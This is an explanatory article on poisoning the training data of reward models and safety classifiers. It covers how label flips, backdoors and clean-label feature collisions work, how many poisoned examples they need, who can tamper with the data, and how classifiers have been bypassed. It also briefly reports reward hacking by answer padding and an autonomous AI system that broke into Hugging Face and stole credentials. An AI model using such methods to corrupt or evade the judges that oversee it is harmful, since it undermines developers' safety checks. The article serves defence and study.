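# Poisoned Training Data in Reward Models and Safety Classifiers

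## How reward models and safety classifiers are trained

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. Any model that learns from examples is vulnerable. The damage can spread furthest when the poisoned model is a judge, meaning a model whose scores people use to train, filter or evaluate another model. A fault in the judge's data can then affect systems that were not trained on that data.

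Judges include reward models, safety classifiers and LLM judges. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers to give an answer a numerical score. A safety classifier labels a prompt or an answer as harmful or harmless, and developers often block what it labels harmful. An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that grades or ranks answers in words or points. It may need only written instructions, with no special training. The policy is the model that writes the answers, and developers use a judge to train it or filter its answers.

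### What judges are for

Developers use judges as a training signal, a filter and a test. The training signal is the oldest use. People can compare thousands of answers by hand, but training a policy requires far more judgments than that, so developers use a reward model instead.

Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic released in June 2026, uses separate classifiers to filter requests. They check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. At launch, when a classifier fired, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, and they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two newest models are the same underlying system, but Fable's safeguards allow the company to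 offer it to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Language models are also used to grade safety tests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. A language model then judged whether each answer they obtained held enough harmful detail to count as a success. Such graders make mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in a public demonstration of the same defence, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and that a corrected rerun would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes.

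### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard way to train a policy with a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides RLHF into four stages.

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on example conversations, so that it answers in a usable form. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples.
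2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks which is better by some standard, such as harmlessness. The prompt, the two answers and the label together make a preference pair.
3. Developers train a reward model to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score.
4. They train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The third stage usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

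P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of two points gives A a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the log loss, summed over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, use a slightly more general version that also admits ties.

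The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a single score means nothing on its own for an auditor to check. A wrong label also pushes hardest on the scores when the model is most confident in the right answer. Suppose the reward model already scores answer A two points above answer B. A label that agrees gives a loss of 0.13 and barely changes the scores. A reversed label gives a loss of 2.13 and pushes on the gap about seven times as hard. Many correct labels on similar pairs will push the gap the other way, and whether they outweigh the poisoned labels depends on how many there are and how closely their pairs resemble the poisoned ones. Resemblance matters because the reward model is a neural network, so changing its weights to fit one pair also changes the scores of similar answers.

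Even a reward model trained on clean data disagrees with some human labels. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr trained one that ranked 73% of unseen pairs the same way as the human annotator, which was on a par with the best results on that dataset at the time. Because the model disagreed with the annotator on more than a quarter of honestly labeled pairs, disagreement alone is weak evidence of tampering.

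In the fourth stage, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. No person labels the new answers, so a preference that the reward model learned from a few hundred comparisons can determine how a very large number of texts are scored.

### From a written policy to a safety classifier

A safety classifier learns from single examples labeled harmful or harmless, instead of from pairs. Language models now write many of these examples. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after their constitution, a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. The list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

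Sharma and colleagues gave the constitution to a language model that had no safety training and had it write questions across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to each. Another prompted model removed the cases where the first had refused. The team produced more examples by translating the remaining ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model write new attacks based on descriptions of existing ones. They also added harmless material so that the classifier would not learn to block ordinary questions.

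*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a newer pipeline of the same type. A language model extracts the separate rules from the constitution and writes dangerous and benign questions for each, varying the tone, the information wanted and the apparent expertise of the person asking. Some of the benign questions contain pathogen names and laboratory terms to teach the classifier that technical vocabulary is not in itself a sign of harm. A final step removes near-duplicates. In this type of pipeline, the label comes from the rule that produced the question, so an error in a rule, or in the program that applies it, can mislabel many related examples.

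Developers then fine-tune a language model on the labeled texts. The classifier estimates a probability p that a text is harmful, and its loss is −log p when the label is "harmful" and −log(1 − p) when the label is "harmless". This is the same log loss as in the Bradley-Terry case, applied to one text instead of a pair. A reversed label again produces the largest gradients on examples that the model had classified correctly.

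To act on a classifier's probability, a system needs a threshold, the score above which it intervenes. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags) but raises the false negative rate (the share of harmful inputs that it passes). Developers commonly fix the false positive rate they can tolerate and accept the resulting detection rate. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives, including an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Bowers and colleagues set their threshold to give 1% false positives on about 5,000 harmless questions, mostly from biology and medicine. These calibration examples also need protection, because harmful text slipped into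 the "harmless" set would push the threshold up and let more harmful inputs through, even if the training data were clean.

Cautious classifiers can refuse too many requests. An early prototype that put robustness first refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues reported that a later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but it covered only chemical weapons. Their improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% when applied to the prototype's wider constitution, so that figure is the fairer comparison with the prototype.

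*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation, which has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes as it writes. The probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the second stage, a fine-tuned language model that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the probe can raise many more false alarms without annoying users because it escalates an exchange instead of refusing it. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. If the probe wrongly passes an exchange, however, the second stage never evaluates it.

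Developers also retrain these classifiers after deployment. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to exempt benign uses, generated new training data from it, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still flagged dangerous and dual-use material. Anthropic reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the change cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Each such update creates a new dataset that defenders need to check.

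### Kinds of poisoning

A poisoned sample is a training example that someone has added or altered to change what the model learns. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned. For example, Rando and Tramèr used a dataset of about 42,500 preference pairs, in which 212 poisoned pairs make a rate of 0.5%.

| Kind | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | The attacker reverses a label and leaves the text alone | The annotator preferred answer A, and the record now shows B |
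| Injected samples | The attacker adds new examples, choosing the text and often the label | Harmful questions marked "harmless" join a classifier's training set |
| Clean-label poisoning | Every label looks correct to a reviewer, and the damage comes from the choice or wording of the examples | Many truly harmful prompts all mention one nationality, until the classifier treats the name itself as a sign of harm |
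| Backdoor | The judge misbehaves only when a chosen feature, the trigger, is present | A classifier blocks a dangerous question but passes it when it contains a certain phrase |
| Damage confined to one topic or group | The judge errs on one subject, with no trigger needed | A reward model overrates answers that recommend one company's products |

One attack can belong to several rows. Rando and Tramèr studied an annotator who submits harmful prompts containing a trigger and then marks the more harmful answer as better. This attack combines injection, false labels and a backdoor. They also tried poisoning only the prompts on one harmful topic. The attacker in Wu and colleagues' study can only flip labels, up to a fixed number, and aims to promote or demote chosen outcomes without a trigger.

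Two measurements describe the result. Clean accuracy is the judge's accuracy on ordinary test data without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the judge gives the output the attacker wants. A backdoored judge can score high on both, so a good result on an evaluation set (held-out examples or votes developers use to decide whether a model is good enough) does not rule out a backdoor. The meaning of "attack success rate" varies between papers. Bowers and colleagues, for example, report a "backdoor success rate" and use "attack success rate" only for attacks made without the trigger.

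### Failures that look like poisoning

A reward model or safety classifier can fail badly even when its training data is clean. The most common case is an input crafted to fool it after training. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get answers past an earlier classifier by having the model it monitored call chemical reagents "food flavorings". The classifier had learned what its developers intended, but it was given the answer without the question, so searching its training data would not have revealed the problem. Giving it both made such attacks harder.

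A policy may also exploit unintentional errors in its reward model, a problem researchers call reward hacking. When people attacked Sharma and colleagues' prototype, some of their best scores came from very long answers, which collected points from the automated grader through sheer volume. Nobody had planted this weakness, but a policy trained against the same grader would also have been rewarded for padding its answers.

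Faults in the software around a judge can look much like the effects of poisoned training data from outside. One apparent universal jailbreak in the same trial turned out to be a programming error that let users receive up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged the answer. Bowers and colleagues point out that an insider could also write an exception into that software on purpose. An investigator who looks only at the training data will miss such an exception.

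### Why judges are a distinct target

One reward model can score the training of many policies, and one classifier can guard several products, so poisoned data in either can affect many systems. The outputs of these models are also used to train other classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues trained a version of their probe on scores from a larger constitutional classifier instead of the dataset's original labels. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of its own conversations and used the results to improve Anthropic's other classifiers. They report that Claude caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a 1% false positive rate. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, so harmful conversations that both missed would not lower it.

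The data is also hard to clean. A developer of an ordinary chatbot can remove instructions for making weapons from the training text, but a safety classifier must be trained on such text to recognise it. Datasets for judging harmlessness likewise contain many answers that a model should not give. The presence of dangerous material therefore does not show that a dataset has been poisoned. Reviewers have to check whether each label is correct, which takes longer and, in a field like virology, requires an expert.

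A preference pair may have no correct label. Wu and colleagues argue that even a person who reads every comparison cannot reliably identify the poisoned ones, because a strange choice may honestly reflect unusual taste. This argument is strongest for matters such as tone, style or product recommendations, and weaker where annotators had written instructions. If they were told to choose the less harmful answer, and the label favours working instructions for a poison over a refusal, a reviewer can call that an error. Classifier labels are even easier to check because the constitution defines what they should be, although reviewers may still disagree about requests that could serve both medicine and weapons research.

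## Finding out who can alter the data

A defender should first list every person, organisation and program that can write to a judge's training set, the examples that set a classifier's threshold, or the evaluation set, including any public leaderboard votes that count towards it. The defender also needs to know whether each of them controls an example's content, its label, or which examples go into the set. An annotator who only picks the better of two answers can flip labels but cannot plant a trigger phrase. The owner of a web page can change its text or pictures, but usually not the label that a dataset attaches to them. An engineer who writes a filtering script can skew the judge without editing any example, by dropping all the examples of one kind.

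### Annotators and users

Wu and colleagues point out that attackers can become annotators by signing up on a crowd-work site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or getting hired through an outsourcing firm, or they can bribe existing annotators. Pay in this industry can be low, so bribes are probably cheap. Some contractors who reviewed answers from Google's Bard chatbot earned $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Fortune (2023) cites a report that workers in Kenya earned $2 an hour for making ChatGPT less toxic.

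Users who can only approve or disapprove of a chatbot's answers can still teach it falsehoods if it is trained on their ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who asks a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then approves the answer when the false one comes up. They trained a small open model on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the attacker. On two-option questions about invented things, the model went from choosing the false option 5% of the time to 65%.

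The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the false content. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant, appearing in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions with 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues trained the policy directly on the ratings, so their experiment did not test how a separate reward model would respond.

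In this attack, the user's prompt contains the approved answer almost word for word, so a filter can look for that overlap. The attack also assumes that one user can supply hundreds of ratings. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which draws on Google's experience with spam and abuse, recommends limiting the number of examples each user can contribute. With a limit of five ratings per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to submit 200 ratings.

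Reports of harmful content are also labels, so someone who reports a harmless post as abuse attaches a false label to a real text. Someone who writes the text they report controls both the text and the label. Some developers generate many new training examples from each newly reported jailbreak, which would multiply the effect of a false report. Bursztein advises against penalising content based on user feedback alone. It makes sense to take the same precaution in training by having a reviewer or an independent system confirm each report before it becomes a training example.

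### Web pages and public datasets

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever controls an address at the time of download decides what the user receives. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten such datasets and found that an attacker could often buy control of at least 0.01% of the images for $60 a year.

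To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for pictures that had changed after a domain got a new owner. They found no sign of an attack, only a domain reseller that returned an advertisement in place of each picture.

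Carlini and colleagues then tested whether altered images could corrupt a safety filter. The image generator Stable Diffusion comes with a filter for sexual images. This filter uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to represent an image and a matching text by similar lists of numbers. The filter blocks any image whose numbers are too close to those of certain sexual concepts.

The team tried to make the filter block harmless pictures. For each of ten chosen pictures, they found 1,000 captions that the dataset's index marked as unsafe, kept the captions, and replaced their images with the harmless picture. They then trained a new CLIP model on the altered dataset of about 400 million images. The 1,000 copies of each picture made up 0.00025% of the data. The paper reports a success rate above 90% in its main text but 90% in an appendix, and the appendix figure would mean nine of the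 ten pictures.

The team altered only its own copy of the data, but buying the necessary domains would have cost no more than $1,000 in total. The experiment tested whether the filter would wrongly flag pictures chosen in advance, not whether the same method could get sexual pictures past it. A search for duplicate images should also have exposed this version of the attack. But a defender who checked only the filter's own list of concepts would have found nothing wrong, because the poison was in the training data of the model the filter was built on.

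A cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes whenever a file changes, prevents this kind of substitution. The publisher records a hash of each image, and the user's software discards any download that does not match. This check can remove a lot of data, because even harmless resizing changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six datasets added hashes, but three large datasets released later did not have them.

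Anyone can edit Wikipedia. Its editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on stored snapshots of the site, which were taken on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have put malicious text into the stored copies of 6.5% of English articles. That estimate doesn't account for editing limits or bans. Their data suggest that editors undo about 50% of such edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so holding a snapshot back for a day and then applying trusted editors' corrections would remove most of the malicious text.

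Publishers usually distribute preference datasets as complete files, so expired domains matter less for them. It is more useful to check who contributed examples and who can replace the files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in at the company, which hosts many public datasets and models. The intruder, an autonomous AI system, uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's servers, then stole credentials and moved on to other systems. The Record linked the attack to OpenAI's models. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The incident is still a reason to load unfamiliar datasets on an isolated machine, since one that can run code may give its author access to the rest of the training data.

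### Platforms, models and staff

A developer may also hand a clean dataset to an outside company that trains the reward model. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) built a malicious training platform that used a classifier to find preference pairs involving hate speech in a customer's data, then reversed their labels before training. Customers working on other topics would have received normal results.

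The test dataset had 6,192 pairs, about a quarter of them on the targeted topic. Entezami and Naseh trained two small reward models on it. Reversing all the targeted labels reduced one model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and the other's from 66.7% to 63.4%. When the platform reversed only a quarter of the targeted labels, or about 6% of the dataset, accuracy fell by one to two percentage points. A customer could easily mistake such a drop for ordinary variation between training runs. But on a separate set of texts related to hate speech, the poisoned models generally gave higher scores than the clean ones.

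All the models in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, so the size of the effect may not carry over to modern reward models, though the access problem does. Customers can test for tampering by keeping back some pairs on each sensitive topic and trying the finished model on them. Checking the dataset before uploading it would not help, because the platform changes the labels afterwards. Similar tests are useful for open-source training software, which an attacker could alter in the same way.

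When a language model generates synthetic samples, an attacker could edit the written rules, change the model's prompts, or tamper with the model itself, so all three need protection. The labels may come straight from the rules, so reviewers should check changes to the rules as carefully as changes to the software before approving them. Experts should also label a random sample without seeing the generated labels.

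Staff with access to the data may be able to change all of this, and access can be wider than managers realise. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data, kept project files in online documents that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The exposed files included confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. If an outsider changed a labeling manual, honest annotators who followed it would produce false labels.

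Developers usually build judges from existing models, often downloaded ones. The image-filter experiment showed how a judge can inherit a fault from the model it is built on. A hash can confirm that the downloaded file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher trained it on clean data.

### Entry points, costs and controls

The costs below are rough, because few researchers have priced these attacks.

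| Entry point | What an attacker can change | Cost to the attacker | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Labels, and also text if annotators write the prompts | Little or nothing to join, and the work is paid | Give each pair to several independent annotators, include pairs with known answers, and limit each person's share |
| Public preference datasets | Text, labels and choice of samples | Free to publish a new dataset; an existing one requires a contributor's access or stolen credentials | Use a fixed version with a recorded hash, and check a sample of its labels |
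| User ratings | Labels directly, and text indirectly through prompts | Free accounts and a few hundred ratings | Limit ratings per account, and discard those where the prompt dictated the answer |
| Reports of harmful content | Labels, and also text if the reporter supplies it | Free for one report; many accounts for a campaign | Confirm reports before using them for training |
| Web pages gathered by crawlers | Text or images, but usually not labels | Often $60 a year or less for 0.01% of an image dataset in 2023, according to Carlini and colleagues | Check hashes, and delay snapshots of pages that anyone can edit |
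| Models that generate synthetic samples | Text, labels and choice of samples | Access to the rules, the prompts or the generator | Review every change, use a fixed version of the generator, and have experts relabel a sample |
| Outside training platforms | Labels in the test by Entezami and Naseh; potentially everything | Running a platform or compromising popular software | Test the finished model on private examples from each sensitive topic |
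| Staff with data access | Everything | A job, a bribe or a stolen password | Require a second person's approval, and keep a log that staff cannot edit |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing in the judge's own dataset, but the judge can inherit hidden faults | Training and publishing a model | Choose a known publisher, check the hash, and test the model for backdoors |

Hash checks reliably detect changes made to a file after the publisher recorded its hash, but they can't detect data that was bad from the start. Limits on individual annotators and users are a weaker defense because one attacker may control many accounts.

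### Documented incidents

As of December 2026, nobody is publicly known to have deliberately poisoned a deployed reward model or AI safety classifier. This is only limited reassurance, because a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests and its owner may never notice. The evidence is much better for deliberate attacks on the training data of older classifiers, especially spam filters and malware detectors.

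Email providers let users mark messages as "not spam", and spammers have exploited this on a large scale. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using bots to vote from hijacked accounts so that the filter would treat their messages as legitimate and they could keep sending longer. The paper's detection method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, which could have cast 5.5 million votes even with a limit of five per account.

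Bursztein reports at least four large, malicious attempts to mislead Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, but does not say whether any succeeded. Bursztein also describes a 2017 campaign in which users of the message board 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings. The campaign targeted the app's ranking in app stores, so it is not a known case of a poisoned classifier.

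Malware detection offers the closest precedent for one judge passing false labels to others. VirusTotal is a service that collects suspicious files and shares them with security companies. Krebs on Security (2015) recounts an experiment, first publicised in 2010, in which a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that the security company Kaspersky's software had flagged them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared the files dangerous. Developers who train one AI classifier on another's outputs take a similar risk if they do not check the labels independently.

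Kaspersky Lab (2015) says that a real attack followed in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, causing several antivirus companies, including Kaspersky itself, to flag legitimate files. Reuters reported allegations by former employees that Kaspersky had used such a technique against its rivals, which the company denied. Whoever was responsible, the manipulation was deliberate and affected security products in use. The extent of the damage is unclear, because antivirus software also produces false alarms for other reasons.

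AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, lists another VirusTotal case. Someone used a program to produce many altered versions of one piece of ransomware. Some would not run, yet they were classified as the same ransomware family. The alterations were intentional, but their purpose is unknown.

Contract annotators have also deliberately submitted bad data to get paid, not to change a model's behaviour. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises internal Scale AI documents, obtained by Inc. magazine, that describe contractors on a Google project submitting gibberish, false information and AI-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024. Former contractors said that many were paid anyway, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location. Scale AI disputes the account and says it removed spam before delivering data to customers.

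Other bad labels are honest mistakes. Fortune describes raters under pressure to work quickly, although Google disputed their claim that an automated system flagged them for being slow. User ratings can also harm a model without any coordination among users, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Careless work tends to produce scattered errors, while an attacker's false labels all push the judge in the same direction. If the account of the Google project is accurate, the project's checks would probably also have missed a few hundred plausible labels from a careful attacker.

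## What altered preference data does to a reward model

The effect of a false label depends mostly on how many unaltered labels bear on the same question. An attacker may need to flip thousands of labels to change how a reward model scores answers in general, but only a few dozen to change how it scores something that rarely appears in the rest of the dataset.

### How flipped labels move a score

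Suppose a developer has 40,000 preference pairs, each comparing a concise answer (A) with a long-winded one (B), and honest annotators preferred A in 75% of them. Turned around, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the gap between two scores that best fits a given share of wins:

r_A − r_B = ln(share won by A / share won by B)

With honest labels the gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. An attacker who wants the model to favour B flips labels that favoured A.

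| Labels flipped | Share of the dataset | Comparisons A now wins | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 4,000 | 10% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 16,000 | 40% | 35% | −0.62 |
| 20,000 | 50% | 25% | −1.10 |

After 4,000 flips the gap has shrunk by almost half, but A still scores higher. Because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, the poisoned model would match honest labels 75% of the time, as before. The attacker has to flip more than 10,000 labels before the model scores B higher. Careless annotators do less harm per mistake, because some of their mistakes favour A and cancel others. It takes 8,000 random flips to bring A's share of the labels down to 65%, and random flips reverse the preference only if they affect more than half of the labels.

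Now suppose that only 40 of the 40,000 pairs contain some rare feature, such as the name of a small company, and that the attacker controls the labels on all 40. These pairs are 0.1% of the data, but they supply all the evidence about that feature. If the answer that names the company wins 39 of the 40 comparisons, and the answers are otherwise alike, the fitted gap is ln(39/1) = 3.66, more than three times A's lead over B under honest labels. If it wins all 40, no finite gap minimizes the loss, so the gap keeps growing until training stops or a penalty on large weights limits it. On a test set with the same mix of pairs, getting every comparison with the company's name wrong would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

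Broad damage therefore requires altering more of the data than narrow damage does. Experiments with ordinary classifiers support the point about broad damage. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that flipping 20% of the labels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, lowered one simple classifier's accuracy by about 7 percentage points and another's by less than one. Entezami and Naseh's malicious platform likewise reversed about a quarter of all labels and lowered accuracy by only a few points.

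Real reward models do not follow this calculation exactly. A neural network trained on thousands of honest comparisons involving other companies may apply some of what it learned to the new name, which would weaken the attack. The 40 false labels may also affect the scores of similar names that the attacker was not targeting.

### Promoting or demoting a chosen answer

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested narrow attacks, in which the attacker picks a target, such as one harmful answer, and tries to promote or demote it. Promotion succeeds to the extent that the reward model scores the target at least as high as the alternatives. To make the task difficult, they tried to promote the targets that a clean reward model scored lowest and demote those it scored highest.

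The attacker must also decide which labels to flip. Trying every combination is impossible because each would require training a new reward model, so the team developed two families of shortcuts.

Gradient methods estimate how a small change in each label would alter the trained model and, in turn, the target's score. They first treat labels as adjustable by degrees, although a real label can only be flipped or left alone, and then flip the labels with the largest estimated effects. Because the attacker does not know the random numbers from which the developer's training will start, the method averages its estimates over many starting points. An exact estimate requires a table of how every pair of the model's parameters interacts, which becomes unmanageable for a large network.

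Similarity methods skip this calculation. To promote a target, the attacker finds the pairs in which the losing answer most resembles the target and makes those answers win. To demote a target, the attacker finds similar answers that won and makes them lose. The team measured resemblance in three ways: by raw input, by internal representation in a clean reward model, and by that model's score. An annotator could apply a rough version of this method without a computer by favouring answers that look like the target.

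The team tried these methods on language-model answers, simulated robots, Atari video games and Amazon product ratings. In the robot and game tests, the reward model compared recorded sequences of movements. For the Amazon tests, the team turned ratings into pairwise comparisons of customers' comments.

| Reward model's task | Result of the best promotion attack | Better family of methods |
|---|---|---|
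| Harmlessness of language-model answers | 100% success with 0.3% of labels flipped | Similarity; gradient methods were too costly to run |
| Simulated robots | About 90% success on one robot and just over 50% on two others, with 10% flipped | Gradient, though similarity was about as good with few flips |
| Atari games | Nearly 50% success with 5% flipped | About equal |
| Amazon ratings, neural network | 60–70% success with 1% flipped, 100% with 5% | Similarity |
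| Amazon ratings, linear model | 100% success with 10% flipped | Gradient, by a small margin |

Demotion was somewhat easier than promotion in the robot tests. For a simulated hopping robot, flipping 1% of the labels (about 12 of 1,250) demoted the best sequence almost every time. The attacks had only a small effect on test accuracy, especially when the attacker flipped 5% of the labels or fewer. Wu and colleagues argue that even a drop of more than ten percentage points might not arouse suspicion, because developers expect people's preferences to differ. But a developer who has trained on similar data and knows what accuracy to expect would probably be suspicious of a drop that large.

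The team trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on about 30,000 comparisons of which answer was less harmful. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, gave the attacker a 100% success rate for both promotion and demotion. This was the best result, but it should be treated with caution because the team had the resources for only one run, compared with five in each of the other settings.

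The attack was also easier because the dataset draws on a limited set of prompts and answers, so many of its answers are identical or nearly so. An attacker who wants to promote one answer can flip the labels on its near-copies, and each flip also raises the target's score. As with the rare feature in the 40,000-pair example, a small group of labels supplies most of the evidence about the target and its copies. In a more varied dataset, an attacker might find too few similar answers for this to work.

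The damage carried over to a policy trained with the reward model. Before the attack, the policy gave a randomly chosen target answer less than 1% of the time. It gave that answer 93% of the time when 1% of the reward model's labels were flipped, and 99% of the time when 5% were flipped.

A single annotator might have enough labels for such an attack. According to Wu and colleagues, only 70 people labeled the full safety dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs, so four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. Each person labeled about 4,700 pairs on average, while 0.3% of the dataset would be about 1,000. But annotators don't choose their pairs, and someone assigned a random seventieth of the data would see only about a seventieth of the target's near-copies. In the robot and Atari tests, attack success fell only slowly as the attacker saw less of the dataset. Wu and colleagues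 did not report the same test for the language model, where the most striking result depends on finding near-copies.

### Why the best method varies

The size of the model explains part of the difference. The robot data consisted of short lists of numbers, and the reward model was a small network, so gradient methods could estimate each label's effect well. Images and text were too complex for a direct calculation. One approximation took about 12 hours to plan a single attack on an Atari game and still performed poorly. Compressing each image to 20 numbers first worked better, but that discards information about which labels matter.

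Similarity methods need a measure of resemblance that matches how the reward model generalises. Distance between raw pixels was the worst of the three measures in the game Breakout and the best in Qbert. Two Breakout screens can differ in many unimportant pixels but show nearly the same position, or differ only in where the ball is and show very different positions. Distance between scores can fail because a clean reward model may give two unrelated answers the same score, even though flipping a label on one would do little to the other. For the Amazon comments, distance between the texts' numerical representations worked clearly better than distance between scores.

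The type of reward model also affects how many labels an attacker must flip. On the Amazon data, a neural network reached 92.3% test accuracy and a linear model, which scores a text by a simple weighted sum, reached 91.5%. The attacker reached 100% success against the linear model by flipping 10% of the labels, twice as many as against the neural network. One likely reason is that the neural network fitted every training label, including the false ones, while the linear model could not fit all the conflicting labels. A developer who gives up less than a percentage point of accuracy could therefore gain some protection, but the linear model is still vulnerable.

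A gradient method that relied on one pretrained network almost always failed in the robot tests, probably because the developer's network started training from different random weights. The same method did best against the linear Amazon model, whose training should end at nearly the same weights wherever it starts.

Resistance to one attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to others. A test should include at least one similarity method, because such a method needs little enough compute to run on a large reward model and was often as good as the alternatives. The defenses the team tried did not stop its attack on the language model.

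### Clean-label poisoning of image preferences

Rereading the pairs can expose flipped labels, but not clean-label poisoning. *BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tried this kind of attack on reward models that score how well a generated image fits its prompt and how much people would like it.

Their reward model has two parts. CLIP, the same type of model that underlies the Stable Diffusion filter, turns the prompt and the picture into 768 numbers each. A small network turns these 1,536 numbers into a score, without access to the picture itself. The team trained only the small network on human preferences and left CLIP unchanged.

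That makes a feature collision possible, in which two pictures look different to a person but produce similar numbers. One of the team's goals was to make an image generator add glasses whenever a prompt described an old person. An attacker can take a picture of an old person without glasses and alter its pixels slightly, so that it looks much the same but CLIP produces numbers similar to those for a person wearing glasses. The attacker then submits this picture for comparison with a less attractive one. An annotator prefers the altered picture, and the label is correct for what the annotator saw, but the small network learns to reward the numbers that stand for glasses.

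The team used about 13,000 human-labeled pairs and a poisoning rate of 3%. It made the poisoned pictures with three different image generators, then used the resulting reward models to train SD Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion.

| Reward model's training data | Test pictures with glasses |
|---|---|
| Clean | About 11% |
| Poisoned with pictures that openly show glasses | 92–100% |
| Poisoned with altered pictures that appear not to | 73–83% |

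Hiding the glasses made the attack 15 to 24 percentage points less successful, but it still worked in most cases. The reward models had also learned the false preference strongly, scoring the preferred picture in a poisoned pair at least 0.90 higher than the rejected one on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

These figures are for one easily drawn object. The attack was less reliable for other goals, even without collisions. When the team tried to make SD Turbo add blood to pictures of traffic accidents, the attack worked in 17% to 88% of cases, depending on which generator had made the poisoned pictures. On newly worded prompts, the lowest figure fell to 6%. Some attacks also worked better at a 1% poisoning rate than at 2% or 3%, which suggests that luck had a large influence. Duan and colleagues did not report the uncertainty in their results.

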